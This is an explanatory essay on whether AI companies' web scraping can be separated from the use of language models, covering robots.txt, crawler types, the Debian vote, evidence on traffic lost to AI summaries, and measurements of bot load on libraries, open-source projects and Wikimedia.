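# Is AI companies' mass scraping of the web a separate problem from the use of large language models?

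## Background: how web pages become a language model, and what "separable" means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Companies need an enormous amount of text to build one, and they get much of it by scraping, which means using a program to copy the content of web pages. People who run websites have objected that scraping can overload their servers, that it can go ahead after they have refused it, and that nobody asked them first. People disagree about whether these objections also apply to those who use the finished models. Site operators, regulators, organisations writing rules on AI use and people deciding whether to use a chatbot may each have to take a side, and it helps them to know how web pages are used to produce a chatbot's answers.

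### One page's path into a model

Suppose a gardening club has put a guide to pruning old apple trees on its website. A crawler is a program that automatically requests web pages and follows their links to find more. When a crawler finds a link to the guide, it requests the page from the club's server. The request includes a user agent, a line of text naming the program. The crawler's operator chooses that name and can choose a false one. The server sends the page, and the crawler stores a copy on its operator's machines.

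That operator need not be the company that trains the model. *The AI data scraping challenge*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, names Common Crawl, which makes scraped pages freely available, and Bright Data, which sells them. So several models may be trained on pages collected in one visit to the club's site.

Developers then filter the pages. They remove menus, adverts, spam and duplicates, and may drop sites whose owners have refused permission. Software splits the remaining text into tokens (words or parts of words) and adds them to a training set that can run to trillions of tokens.

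The model itself is a very long list of numbers, its weights. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next token, and compares the result with the token that really follows. The usual penalty, or loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. Say the guide reads "prune in late winter". If the model gave "winter" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and if it gave 0.5 the loss is about 0.7. The program then moves each weight *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

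*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this until it has worked through the whole training set. The guide changes the weights slightly, and that change is mixed in with the changes from everything else. The finished model contains no file of the guide, but models do sometimes store parts of their training text closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

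After more training on examples of good answers, the company releases the model, either as a service on its own computers or as a file of weights that anyone can download. The model can answer many questions from its weights alone, without contacting the gardening club's website. For others, the chatbot uses retrieval, in which software looks up pages when the question is asked and gives them to the model to write its answer from. If someone asks when to prune an old Bramley, that software may request the club's guide, perhaps years after the crawler copied it.

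The club's server therefore does work at two stages, crawling and retrieval. Filtering, training and release happen on other people's machines and put no load on the club's server.

### What a request costs a server

Answering one request for one page usually takes few resources, but the amount depends on where the page comes from. Many larger sites use a network of data centres that keep copies, or caches, of pages near their readers. Cloudflare runs such a network, which Wildani and Ahmad describe in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*. If the nearest data centre has a copy of the page, it sends that copy. If not, it has to request the page from the site's own server, the origin. They compare this to a library ordering a book it lacks through inter-library loan. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, described a similar system in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer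 newspaper. The foundation's local data centres hold frequently requested articles, and an article nobody has opened for a while has to come from the core data centre.

Human readers mostly want the same popular pages, while crawlers tend to go through a whole site, including pages no person has opened in years, so many more of their requests reach the origin. Wildani and Ahmad add that crawlers send many requests at once, follow dead links, and run as several separate copies that each request the same pages as if they were new visitors. A crawler going through old pages can also push the pages readers want out of Cloudflare's cache, which makes room by discarding whatever has gone longest without a request. A small site without such a network is worse off because every request reaches its one machine, and if that machine builds each page on demand from a database, every request also uses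 computing time.

Wildani and Ahmad distinguish gathering training data from retrieval, a distinction that matters for remedies. A company gathering training data can wait, so a site could queue its requests or delay them until a quiet hour. A site can't delay retrieval in the same way, because a person is waiting for an answer.

### robots.txt

Crawlers caused trouble long before language models. In 1993 and 1994, according to The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), some robots "swamped servers with rapid-fire requests", while others fetched the same files repeatedly or entered unsuitable parts of a site, such as scripts that cast a vote. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, wrote the first version of robots.txt after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Robots.txt is a plain text file in which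 a site's owner asks named crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. It was meant for more than reducing server load. When Koster (1994) presented the agreed version that July in *ANNOUNCE*, he recommended it for large archives and also for people who "simply don't want to serve robots".

The gardening club's file might have four lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
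Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is the crawler that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses to gather training text. The single slash covers every page on the site, so the site's owner is asking GPTBot to take nothing in the first two lines. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name, and the owner asks those crawlers in the last two lines to keep out of the drafts folder only.

*RFC 9309*, the current robots.txt specification by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, covers several unclear cases. If two rules conflict, the crawler follows the one with the longer, more specific path. If a site has no robots.txt, crawlers may take everything. If a server error prevents a crawler from fetching the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, so a well-behaved crawler should leave an overwhelmed server alone. Crawlers may use a saved copy of the file, normally for no more than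 a day, so a new refusal can take that long to work.

Obeying these rules is voluntary. The 1994 document described the standard as "not enforced by anybody", and Koster and colleagues warn that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A site that needs to block access has to use something like a password. How far crawlers comply has to be measured.

Since language models arrived, site owners have also used the file to refuse to have their work used for training, for example by disallowing GPTBot. The file fits this job less well, because "Disallow" was a rule about fetching. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) drafted an extension that separates fetching from later use, so that an owner could let a program fetch a page and still state a preference about what happens to the content afterwards. A simpler shared signal against training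 has made more headway. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to honour it, with the technical work to follow in the coming months. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began recognising it the same day, though a rule that names Anthropic's own training crawler still takes priority. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google the signal will also cover "grounding", which is retrieval for its Gemini models.

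### Three kinds of automated visitor

AI companies send programs to websites for three purposes. A training crawler gathers text for training models. A search crawler builds an index so a chatbot can find pages later. A user-triggered fetcher requests a page because someone has just asked a chatbot or agent a question. OpenAI and Anthropic each give the three programs separate names, so a site can block one and allow another.

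| Kind | OpenAI | Anthropic | What refusing it in robots.txt does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Asks the company to leave the site out of training |
| Search crawler | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | Removes the site from ChatGPT's search answers, apart from plain links; may make it less visible in Claude's |
| User-triggered fetcher | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | May have no effect at OpenAI; stops Claude from opening the page for a user |

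The companies disagree about the last row. Google defines a crawler as a program that discovers and scans sites automatically, and a fetcher as one that typically makes a single request for a user. It says these fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a person asked for the page. This makes some sense, since nobody expects a web browser to check robots.txt either. But the club's server still has to answer the request, and the person who asked may never see the club's site.

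Crawler names are also only a rough guide to purpose. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search. This saves the server a visit, but the site's owner can't tell from the logs what the crawl was for. Blocking a crawler also mainly affects future collection. Anthropic describes blocking ClaudeBot as a signal about a site's future material and makes no promise about copies it already holds.

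### The two claims

In August 2026, developers at Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, voted on whether any of this should affect the use of models. They ranked eight proposals on LLM use. The proposals, all printed in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), differ considerably on scraping.

People who separate the two argue that adjusting a model's weights does not require anyone to overload a server, fake a user agent or ignore a refusal. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the gardening club agreed to hand over its guide. On this view, particular companies chose to collect data badly, and the sensible response is to act against that conduct rather than the tool. One Debian voter, in the blog post *Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026), called the problems "side states of the current state of affairs" and did not believe that building or operating an LLM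 has to involve them. Lucas Nussbaum's proposal applied the same idea. It listed the "aggressive or non-compliant practices of AI scrapers" among Debian's concerns but allowed AI-assisted work on several conditions, none of which concerns how a model's maker gathered its data.

Matthias Geiger, who proposed a ban, conceded that a single chatbot session puts no great strain on the web. For Geiger that was beside the point, because "the fact that they can be used at all is a direct result" of what the companies did. This is the opposing claim at its strongest. People use the models that exist, and a cleaner model that somebody might have built does nothing for a site that the crawlers of the real ones knocked offline. Opponents can add that users' money and attention help to pay for the next round of crawling. A contributor to Debian's mailing list made the moral charge directly, in a message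 headed *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026): the companies are trying "to make us all complicit in this unethical behaviour". Even Holger Levsen, whose proposal called the technology "just maths and enough training material", thought it impossible to discuss without asking who does the training and how. (Levsen's main objection was to climate damage.)

Debian adopted Marc Haber's proposal, which neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI and holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit. The proposal leaves out scraping, so it did not resolve this argument.

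The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The blogger's claim is about any LLM that someone could build, and Geiger's is about the ones on sale, so both could be true.

### Four senses of "separable"

Scraping and model use are separable if someone can stop, judge or regulate one without the other. This definition covers at least four different questions, and answering yes to one does not mean the answer to the others is yes.

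In the causal sense, the question is how much scraping the use of language models causes, if any. For example, would websites receive fewer requests if people asked chatbots half as many questions? When a question about apple trees sends ChatGPT-User to the club's site, the link is immediate. When the model answers from its weights, any link is slower and depends on how use affects the company's income and its plans for the next model.

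Scraping and model use are separable in the technical sense if the model could exist without the scraping. A developer might train only on text whose owners had agreed to it. *The AI data scraping challenge* mentions agreements of this kind, including OpenAI's deals with AP News and Shutterstock. Whether enough such text exists to make a good model is an empirical question.

Suppose next that a company trained its model on the club's guide despite the club's opt-out, and a club member then uses the model to write the newsletter. She ran no crawler and broke no rule. The moral sense of "separable" concerns whether the company's wrong carries over to the model and to her. The claim that it does is called taint. Answering this question takes an argument about responsibility more than a measurement.

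Finally, the law may or may not treat the acts separately. It could punish a company for how it gathered data and leave the model on sale, or it could also act against the model. *The AI data scraping challenge* notes that the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has required companies to give up certain AI models that they had trained on data without proper consent. The answer can differ between copyright law and data protection law, so each needs its own analysis.

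Two cases show how much the senses can differ. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a laptop with no internet connection sends no request to any website, however many questions they ask, but if the model's maker ignored opt-outs, the moral question is still open. If a model trained entirely on text whose owners agreed is connected to live retrieval, each new question about apple trees can still send a fetcher to the gardening club's server.

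## Sorting the harms: which belong to collection and which to use

The laptop with no connection and the consented model with live retrieval suggest a way to sort complaints about AI companies. Imagine one half of the story away and see whether the harm is still there. This takes two questions:

1. Would the harm remain if the company had gathered its training data with consent and at a gentle pace, and people used the model just as much?
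2. Would it remain if the scraping had gone on as it did, but nobody used the model?

If a training crawler knocks a gardening club's site offline for an afternoon, the outage is a collection harm. A gentler crawler would have left the site running, and the outage would have happened even if nobody ever used the finished model. If members who used to look up pruning dates on the site ask a chatbot instead, the club's loss of visitors is a use harm. Permission for the training data would not bring them back, and they would not have left if nobody used chatbots.

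For some harms, the two answers are the same. If both are no, the harm needs both the collection and the use, so stopping either would end it. If both are yes, either something else is causing the harm, or collection and use are each enough to cause it alone.

The first question concerns training data only. Retrieval counts as use here, because the fetching stops when people stop asking.

### Six complaints

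Server load is a harm of collection when it comes from training crawlers and of use when it comes from user-triggered fetchers. How much comes from each has to be measured. The same division applies when bots ignore robots.txt, because a training crawler does so before the model exists, while a fetcher does so in response to a user's question.

Complaints often combine consent and pay, but a company can ask permission and pay nothing. The lack of consent belongs to collection, because the copying happened whether or not anyone uses the result, and Question 1 removes this harm by assuming consent was given. A claim to a share of the earnings depends on use, because the earnings come from people using the model.

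Reproduction is mostly a harm of use. Suppose the club lets a company train on its guide, and the model later reproduces the guide for a stranger without naming the club. The club still has a complaint unless its permission covered reprinting, and this would not have happened if nobody had used the model. Whether a copy stored in the weights is already an infringement is a question for copyright law.

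| Complaint | Remains after consent and gentle crawling? | Remains if nobody uses the model? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server load | Training crawlers: no. Retrieval: yes | Training crawlers: yes. Retrieval: no | Split by type of visitor |
| Ignored instructions | Training crawlers: no. Retrieval: yes | Training crawlers: yes. Retrieval: no | Split by type of visitor |
| Lack of consent or pay | Consent: no. Pay: possibly | Consent: yes. Pay: hardly | Consent to collection, pay mostly to use |
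| Reproduction of a source's text | Yes, unless the permission covered it | No | Use |
| Readers lost to AI answers | Yes | No | Use |
| Open sites closing themselves off | Depends on the owner's reason | Depends on the owner's reason | Both |

The last row is there because closing a site to crawlers is a reaction to the other harms. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) summarises an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 web domains behind three large training sets. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens in those sets covered by robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5%, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained domains. A robots.txt file doesn't record its owner's motive. An owner worried about bandwidth might readmit a crawler that made fewer requests, but one worried about losing readers probably wouldn't. Longpre and colleagues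 warn that publishers reacting to commercial crawlers end up blocking archives and researchers too.

A site can also lose participants without closing. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) cites earlier research that found participation fell on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, after the release of generative AI. If it fell because people now take their questions to chatbots, asking Stack Overflow's permission before training on it would not have prevented the decline.

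### How many readers do AI answers take?

The table lists lost readers under use, but that assumes AI answers do take readers. Most of the evidence concerns AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google puts above its ordinary search results. Google builds them from pages it looks up for the query, so they are a form of retrieval.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the tracked browsing of 900 consenting US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. When the researchers repeated those searches in April, 12,593 of them, or about 18%, produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16%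 of pages without.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because Google shows summaries for some kinds of search much more than others. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Somebody who types the name of a shop wants to visit the shop and will click, while somebody who asks when to prune an apple tree might have been content with a snippet before AI Overviews existed. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using a regression that controlled for the wording and length of each query and for each person's habits. The difference in clicks remained, though it was smaller for longer queries. They say that data of this kind cannot support a causal claim.

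*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which Agarwal and Ananya Sen used a custom Chrome extension to assign people at random to Google with or without AI Overviews. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, 1,065 desktop users took part. Where a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%, while clicks on adverts stayed flat. Users who saw summaries did not report a better experience. Participants had to opt in and the study lasted two weeks, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone, but random assignment avoids comparing different kinds of search.

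The overall effect on a whole site is harder to determine. Wikipedia is the best-studied case. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human pageviews were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. According to Pew Research Center, the foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the foundation has since called the decline in visits from Google structural, and The Signpost reports that it aims to keep the drop in pageviews from Google under 10% by the end of December.

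A year-on-year fall has no comparison group, however, and readers leave for many reasons. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used German articles as a comparison group, because Google made AI Overviews standard for US users in May 2024 but did not begin doing so in the European Union until early 2025. They took about half a million articles that exist in both English and German, and compared visits from search engines in the five months before the change with the eight months from May. The average English article went from 4,222 visits a month to 3,559, keeping 84.3%, while the average German one went from 624 to 557, keeping 89.2%. Relative to the German articles, the English ones lost about 5.5% of their visits (0.843/0.892 = 0.945). With French articles as the comparison, the loss is 4.8%. They estimate the total loss at about 100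 million visits a month.

Most of the fall in English traffic, then, also happened in German, where AI Overviews were not yet standard. Part of the decline therefore gets two yeses in the sorting procedure, or at least has a cause other than AI Overviews. The 5% estimate can't detect readers lost to chatbots in both languages. It is also probably too low for the searches where a summary did appear, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. The method assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in step without AI Overviews, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's result holds under a moderate departure from that assumption but not a large one. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a loss of 16.5% over a shorter period, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an estimate of about 15% for English Wikipedia. *What Wikipedia Reveals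 About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the referral measure altogether. Even so, all of these estimates show a loss, from about 5% to 16.5%.

Not every site is worse off. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which comments on the discussion site Reddit increased after AI Overviews launched, perhaps because the summaries link to Reddit so often. Commercial publishers report heavier losses, though usually without a comparison group. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but that period began before ChatGPT was released.

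Wikipedia's readers are also its potential volunteers. The Wikimedia Foundation counts about 1.5 billion monthly readers, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors, or roughly one editor for every 5,500 readers. Money from AI companies could make up for lost donations, but it couldn't replace the volunteers who write articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not estimate whether the loss of readers has yet reduced the number of editors.

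This harm belongs to use, even though Google makes the summaries from pages its crawler collected. Refusing Google the club's pruning guide would not keep the club's readers if Google could answer from another site's guide. Google was also crawling these pages for its search engine long before May 2024. Wikipedia lost visits because Google changed what it showed its users.

### Whose consent, and to what?

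The owner has a better reply: "I never agreed to that." Chowdhury describes an unwritten bargain in which sites admitted crawlers and search engines sent visitors back. If Google answers visitors' questions itself, an owner who let its crawler in on those terms can fairly say that Google broke the bargain, even though the crawler did nothing new.

Consent is hard to assign to collection or use alone, because consent to collection depends on the intended use. Question 1 assumes that the company asked permission, but an honest request would have to say what the model is for. A club that would happily let its guide help train a translation tool might refuse if the purpose were to answer its own members' questions. Sites also have to be realistically able to refuse. Chowdhury pointed out in September 2026 that Google supplied about 88% of referral traffic and used one crawler for both search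 and AI, so few sites could turn it away. The opt-out that Google backed the following month may ease this.

Permission to crawl a work can also come from someone other than its author. In *AI scraping & “publicly available web data”*, Butterick, a writer and lawyer, objects to the phrase "publicly available" because it makes people think of pages that authors put online themselves. He found several copies of his own book that a crawler could reach through Anna's Archive, a site that links to copyrighted works. Sites like that don't usually disallow crawlers in robots.txt, so a crawler could obey every instruction it met, crawl slowly, and still collect a book whose author had refused permission.

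Most people seem to want to be asked before companies train AI on their data. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Among practitioners, 64% were against and 31% in favour.

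The sample is not representative. Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025, recruiting through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site. Most respondents were European, and the largest age group was people born between 1981 and 1996. Loakman and Lin also discuss the result as a view about copyrighted material, though they did not mention it in the question. A gap as wide as 90 to 4 would probably still appear in a more representative sample, though it might be smaller.

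The survey has other limits that a bigger sample would not fix. The question offered no middle options, such as an opt-out, payment or a non-profit developer, so we can't tell how many of the 90% would accept one. It also left out the model's purpose. More than half of the public respondents used chatbots. If 90% objected to the training and over 50% used the products, at least 40% must have done both. Those people may think scraping and use are separate matters, or they may think using a chatbot is wrong and do it anyway. The survey results fit either explanation. Even a unanimous answer would not establish that consent is morally required.

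### Where four writers draw the line

Butterick's concern about his living is with how language models are used. People have suggested to him that a model may "learn" from the web so long as it does not plagiarise. He replies that a site running on a language model could learn enough from his work to offer the same value without plagiarising it, and still take the readers his business depends on. He would call this a "ripoff" if a person did it on purpose.

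Nicole Tietz, a programmer who had stopped using LLMs while she thought about the ethics, took a milder view of training in *Can I ethically use LLMs?* (2025). She guessed that if search engines were invented today, most people would end up supporting them, because they mostly send people to the original while LLMs produce something to replace it. She concluded that training on public data is probably fine if there is a robust way to opt out, and added: "What you do with the trained model is another question entirely."

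Some evidence supports her guess. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research on news aggregators, which found that Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News was unavailable in Spain. Google News links brought readers to publishers, while AI Overviews seem to keep them away. But the comparison shows only that people can accept crawling without prior consent when they get visitors in return, which is a reason to care about what they get in return. Tietz thought that even if training were tolerable, it would be unethical to use LLMs without addressing their other problems, such as lost jobs and concentrated power.

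The novelist Robin Sloan comes closest to rejecting the division between harms of collection and harms of use. In *Is it okay?*, Sloan (2025) starts from the fact that a language model needs nearly all the writing on the internet, which he calls Everything, and gets at least half its value from it. He then judges the collection by what the models are used for. He thinks it is not okay if their main application is to crowd out human writing, but probably okay if they deliver some profound public good, or even might. Image generators fail his test because they only make more images. Models like Claude tentatively pass, and he regards the case of computer code as nearly settled.

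The harm that worries Sloan depends on both collection and use. He concedes that a model trained only on newly commissioned writing would make his question moot. He also notes that copying leaves the originals unchanged, so a model that nobody used would take nothing away from anyone. The wrong he has in mind is building a machine out of people's work and then using it to displace them. (A model built from commissioned writing could displace writers too, and Sloan allows that it would raise other questions.) His test is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows a model's main application when crawling begins. A site owner deciding today whether to admit a training crawler would have to guess.

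Cory Doctorow separates collection from use most firmly. In *How To Think About Scraping*, on the blog Pluralistic, he defends scraping even when a site's owner objects, and he defends scraping to train models. He cites the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages and has ignored robots.txt on news sites since 2017 so that people can see when publishers quietly rewrite articles. He also cites a human rights group that used a language model to help estimate who was responsible for killings in Colombia's civil war. He objects instead to companies like Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs to sell face recognition to police, and to employers who want to replace creative workers. He would deal with the first through privacy law and the second through labour law and union contracts.

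Doctorow's examples show that ignoring an owner's instructions is sometimes a public service, so a complaint listed under collection in the table may not be a wrong at all. The table shows only where the complaint would have to be fixed. His remedies don't help everyone, though. A union contract can protect a screenwriter from a studio, but Butterick and the gardening club have no employer to bargain with. He also doesn't discuss sites that crawlers knock offline.

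### How the sorting goes wrong

The most common mistake is to use the word "scraping" for several different complaints. A site operator whose server went down, a novelist whose book turned up in a pirate library and a publisher whose readers have stopped visiting may all say they are against AI scraping. A slower crawler would satisfy the operator, but it would not help the publisher or the novelist, whose own website it may never have visited. An AI company's promise to crawl politely therefore addresses only the operator's complaint, and critics who say that polite crawling would make the models unobjectionable overlook the other two.

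The confusion can also help the companies. Doctorow describes firms defending everything they do by pointing to the linguists and archivists who depend on scraping, as if any limit on the firms would have to apply to those people too. He thinks critics who insist that the benefits and harms can't be separated are making the companies' argument for them.

The other mistake is counting harms twice by listing a high crawl-to-refer ratio as a third harm alongside heavy crawling and lost readers. Cloudflare publishes this ratio, which divides the pages a company's crawlers request by the visitors the company sends back, so it already reflects both. By Chowdhury's account, Anthropic's ratio was roughly 70,900 to one in late June 2025 and below 2,000 to one in July 2026, compared with about five to one for Google. The page requests mostly reflect collection, and the visitor count mostly reflects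 use. Training crawls send no visitors by design, and visits from phone apps often go unrecorded. The ratio can fall because a company crawls less or because more of its users click through, but only less crawling reduces the load on servers.

Financial losses can also be counted twice. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher funded by advertising, with losses the size of Wikipedia's, would forgo roughly $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month. A publisher that claims both this sum and a licence fee set high enough to replace the lost advertising is asking for the same money twice. An outage and an ignored robots.txt file should be listed separately, even when a single crawl causes both, because a crawler can overload a site that never refused it, or copy one page without disruption from a site that did.

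## Measuring the load on websites and finding who causes it

Server load is the only one of the six complaints that a site operator can measure, since a server can log every request it receives. But a count of requests is not much use by itself, because sending one page a thousand times may take less processing than building another page once.

### Why some pages cost more than others

The gardening club's pruning guide takes almost no work to serve, because everyone gets the same page and the server can keep a finished copy. If the club adds a catalogue of 2,000 plants that visitors can filter by features such as height, soil and flowering month, the server has more to do. When someone asks for white, lime-tolerant shrubs under two metres, it has to search its database, sort the results and build the page. Keeping a copy hardly helps, because the next visitor will probably want a different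 combination. Ten yes-or-no filters give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and four ways of sorting the results bring that to 4,096 pages. A person looks at two or three of them, but a crawler that follows every link will try to open them all.

Libraries have this problem on a larger scale. Dohe, who runs digital programmes at the University of Maryland Libraries, writes that crawlers spend hours following search links "whose combinations can be almost infinite". *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) quotes a librarian at the University of North Carolina whose catalogue received about 15 searches containing both "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024. On 4 December alone it received 11,329 such searches, from thousands of different internet addresses.

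Wikis and code-hosting sites also have pages that take a lot of computing to produce. People rarely open old versions of wiki articles, so the software usually has to rebuild them on request. A code-hosting site can compare two saved versions of a program line by line, and a project with 10,000 saved versions has about 50 million possible pairs. No site links to all of those, but the links to comparisons, histories and records of who last changed each line can still outnumber the program's files many times over.

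Sending photographs and videos takes little computing but a lot of bandwidth, and a site can be short of one but not the other. An archive administrator commenting on the technology site OSnews paid nothing extra for bandwidth but didn't have enough computing power to answer all the searches.

### A server that falls behind

Say the club's server can build five catalogue pages a second, and readers normally ask for one a second. A crawler arrives.

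| Crawler's requests per second | Total, with readers | Share of capacity | What readers notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Nothing |
| 2 | 3 | 60% | Little or nothing |
| 4 | 5 | 100% | Pages slow down |
| 10 | 11 | 220% | Pages stop loading |

When the crawler sends ten requests a second, six more requests arrive each second than the server can answer. If *a* requests arrive per second and the server can handle *c*, someone who arrives after *t* seconds waits (*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c* seconds. After one minute there are 360 requests in the queue and a new visitor waits 72 seconds, by which time most people have left. If the crawler stops after ten minutes, the server needs another fifteen minutes to clear the 3,600 requests in the queue. In practice, most servers limit the queue and return errors once it is full. This server would then answer five of every eleven requests, and more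 than half the readers would get an error.

The crawler could have copied all 4,096 pages in about 68 minutes at one request a second, using at most 40% of the server's capacity, and nobody would have noticed. Overloading the server is the clearest kind of collection harm, because a slower crawler gets the same pages.

A second server would not fix the problem, since the two together could deliver only ten pages a second and eleven are requested. Adding more capacity might not help either. Amell (2025) cites the software developer Eric Hellman's observation that AI bots use as many connections as a server offers and send more requests when capacity increases.

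The table also shows why outages surprise operators. In an interview with The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, Weinberg points out that a swarm of crawlers can push a server's load from 15% to 35% with no visible effect, and a later swarm can push it to 90%. Google Analytics, which many sites use to count visitors, leaves out known bots by default, so the staff may see nothing until the site fails.

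### Two surveys of libraries, museums and archives

Weinberg wrote his report for the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University that helps galleries, libraries, archives and museums open up their collections. In April 2025 the lab sent a short questionnaire to the field's mailing lists. It received 43 responses from Europe, North America and Oceania, from institutions ranging from national libraries to small community organisations. It then conducted nine follow-up interviews live and eight by email.

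Of the 43 respondents, 39 had seen traffic rise. Twenty-seven of them attributed the rise at least partly to bots, seven thought bots might be responsible, three did not think they were, and two could not tell. One institution traced a large increase in load to 2021, others saw their first spikes in 2022 or 2023, and several had no trouble until February or March 2025.

According to the interviews, one collection normally had about 500 visits a day, but about once a month it had roughly 10,000 in a day. At another, the load on the server's processor rose from under 25% to 100% shortly before 12:20. Staff restarted the machine, but the load returned to 100% as soon as it came back at about 12:37. The bots had gone by 12:55. A third collection counted a million visits in March 2025, then reduced the figure to 125,000 after filtering out suspected bots. One company that hosts collections for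 other institutions had raised its fees by 10% to cover the extra traffic.

The survey shows that bot trouble goes well beyond a few famous sites and varies a great deal with how each site is built. It can't be used to estimate what proportion of institutions have a problem. Weinberg says that people with bot trouble were almost certainly more likely to answer, so "39 out of 43" can't be read as "nine museums in ten". Some respondents had also detected bots but suffered no harm from them.

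In his summary, Weinberg counts the 27 respondents as blaming bots that gather AI training data, and he introduced the questionnaire as a study of such bots. But the question asked only whether respondents attributed the increase to "bot traffic", so those who answered yes may have meant any kind of bot. Weinberg also calls the attribution "more art than science".

*The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports a similar survey by COAR, an international association of repositories, the sites where universities make research papers free to read. COAR surveyed its members in April 2025 and received 66 responses, 44 of them from Europe, Canada and the United States. According to Amell, over 90% of respondents had trouble with aggressive bots, often several times a week, and the bots slowed their sites or took them offline. These respondents also chose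 whether to answer, so the 90% figure has the same weakness. Still, the two surveys reached partly different institutions in the same month, and both found sudden, repeated swarms of bots.

### What individual operators counted

Open-source software projects were among the first to complain loudly about scraping. Most run their own code-hosting sites, which include pages that take a lot of computation to serve. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) adds that lawsuits are not a practical option for such projects, though some companies have tried them.

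Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that he was spending between 20% and 100% of his working time in any given week dealing with crawlers, and that SourceHut was having dozens of short outages a week. He complained that the crawlers opened the pages that took the most computing to serve, including every page of every project's history. At KDE, which makes a desktop environment for Linux, developers temporarily lost access to their own code-hosting site when traffic from addresses belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba overloaded it.

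GNOME, a rival desktop project, has the most precise figure. It had installed Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can see a page. OSnews reports that the site received 81,000 requests in about two and a half hours, and only 3% passed. That is an average of nine requests a second, about as many as in the club's example. The share of requests from bots may not be exactly 97%, because Anubis sometimes blocks real people, and a bot that can run a browser's code can solve the puzzle. But even if a third of the failed requests came from people, which seems very unlikely, bots would still have sent about 65% of the total.

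Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects, reported in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped pages that May, almost 10 of them in a single day. The bandwidth cost it more than $5,000. It blamed a bug that made the crawler download the same files repeatedly. Also in July, Kyle Wiens, the head of the repair-guide site iFixit, complained publicly that Anthropic's crawler had hit its servers a million times in 24 hours, or about twelve requests a second. Unusually, the crawler identified itself, so Wiens knew whom to complain to.

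The Wikimedia Foundation has published the most about this load. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs scraping the foundation's image library for AI models. It also describes what happened when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. Many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, some of the foundation's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some users. The foundation had built its network to handle such surges, but bots were already using part of the spare capacity.

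Mueller and colleagues also found that bots accounted for at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, meaning requests that reach the core data centres, but only about 35% of pageviews. This suggests that bots produce roughly three and a half times as much of that traffic per pageview as people do (65/35 divided by 35/65). The estimate is crude because bots also fetch many things that don't count as pageviews, such as pages on the foundation's bug tracker.

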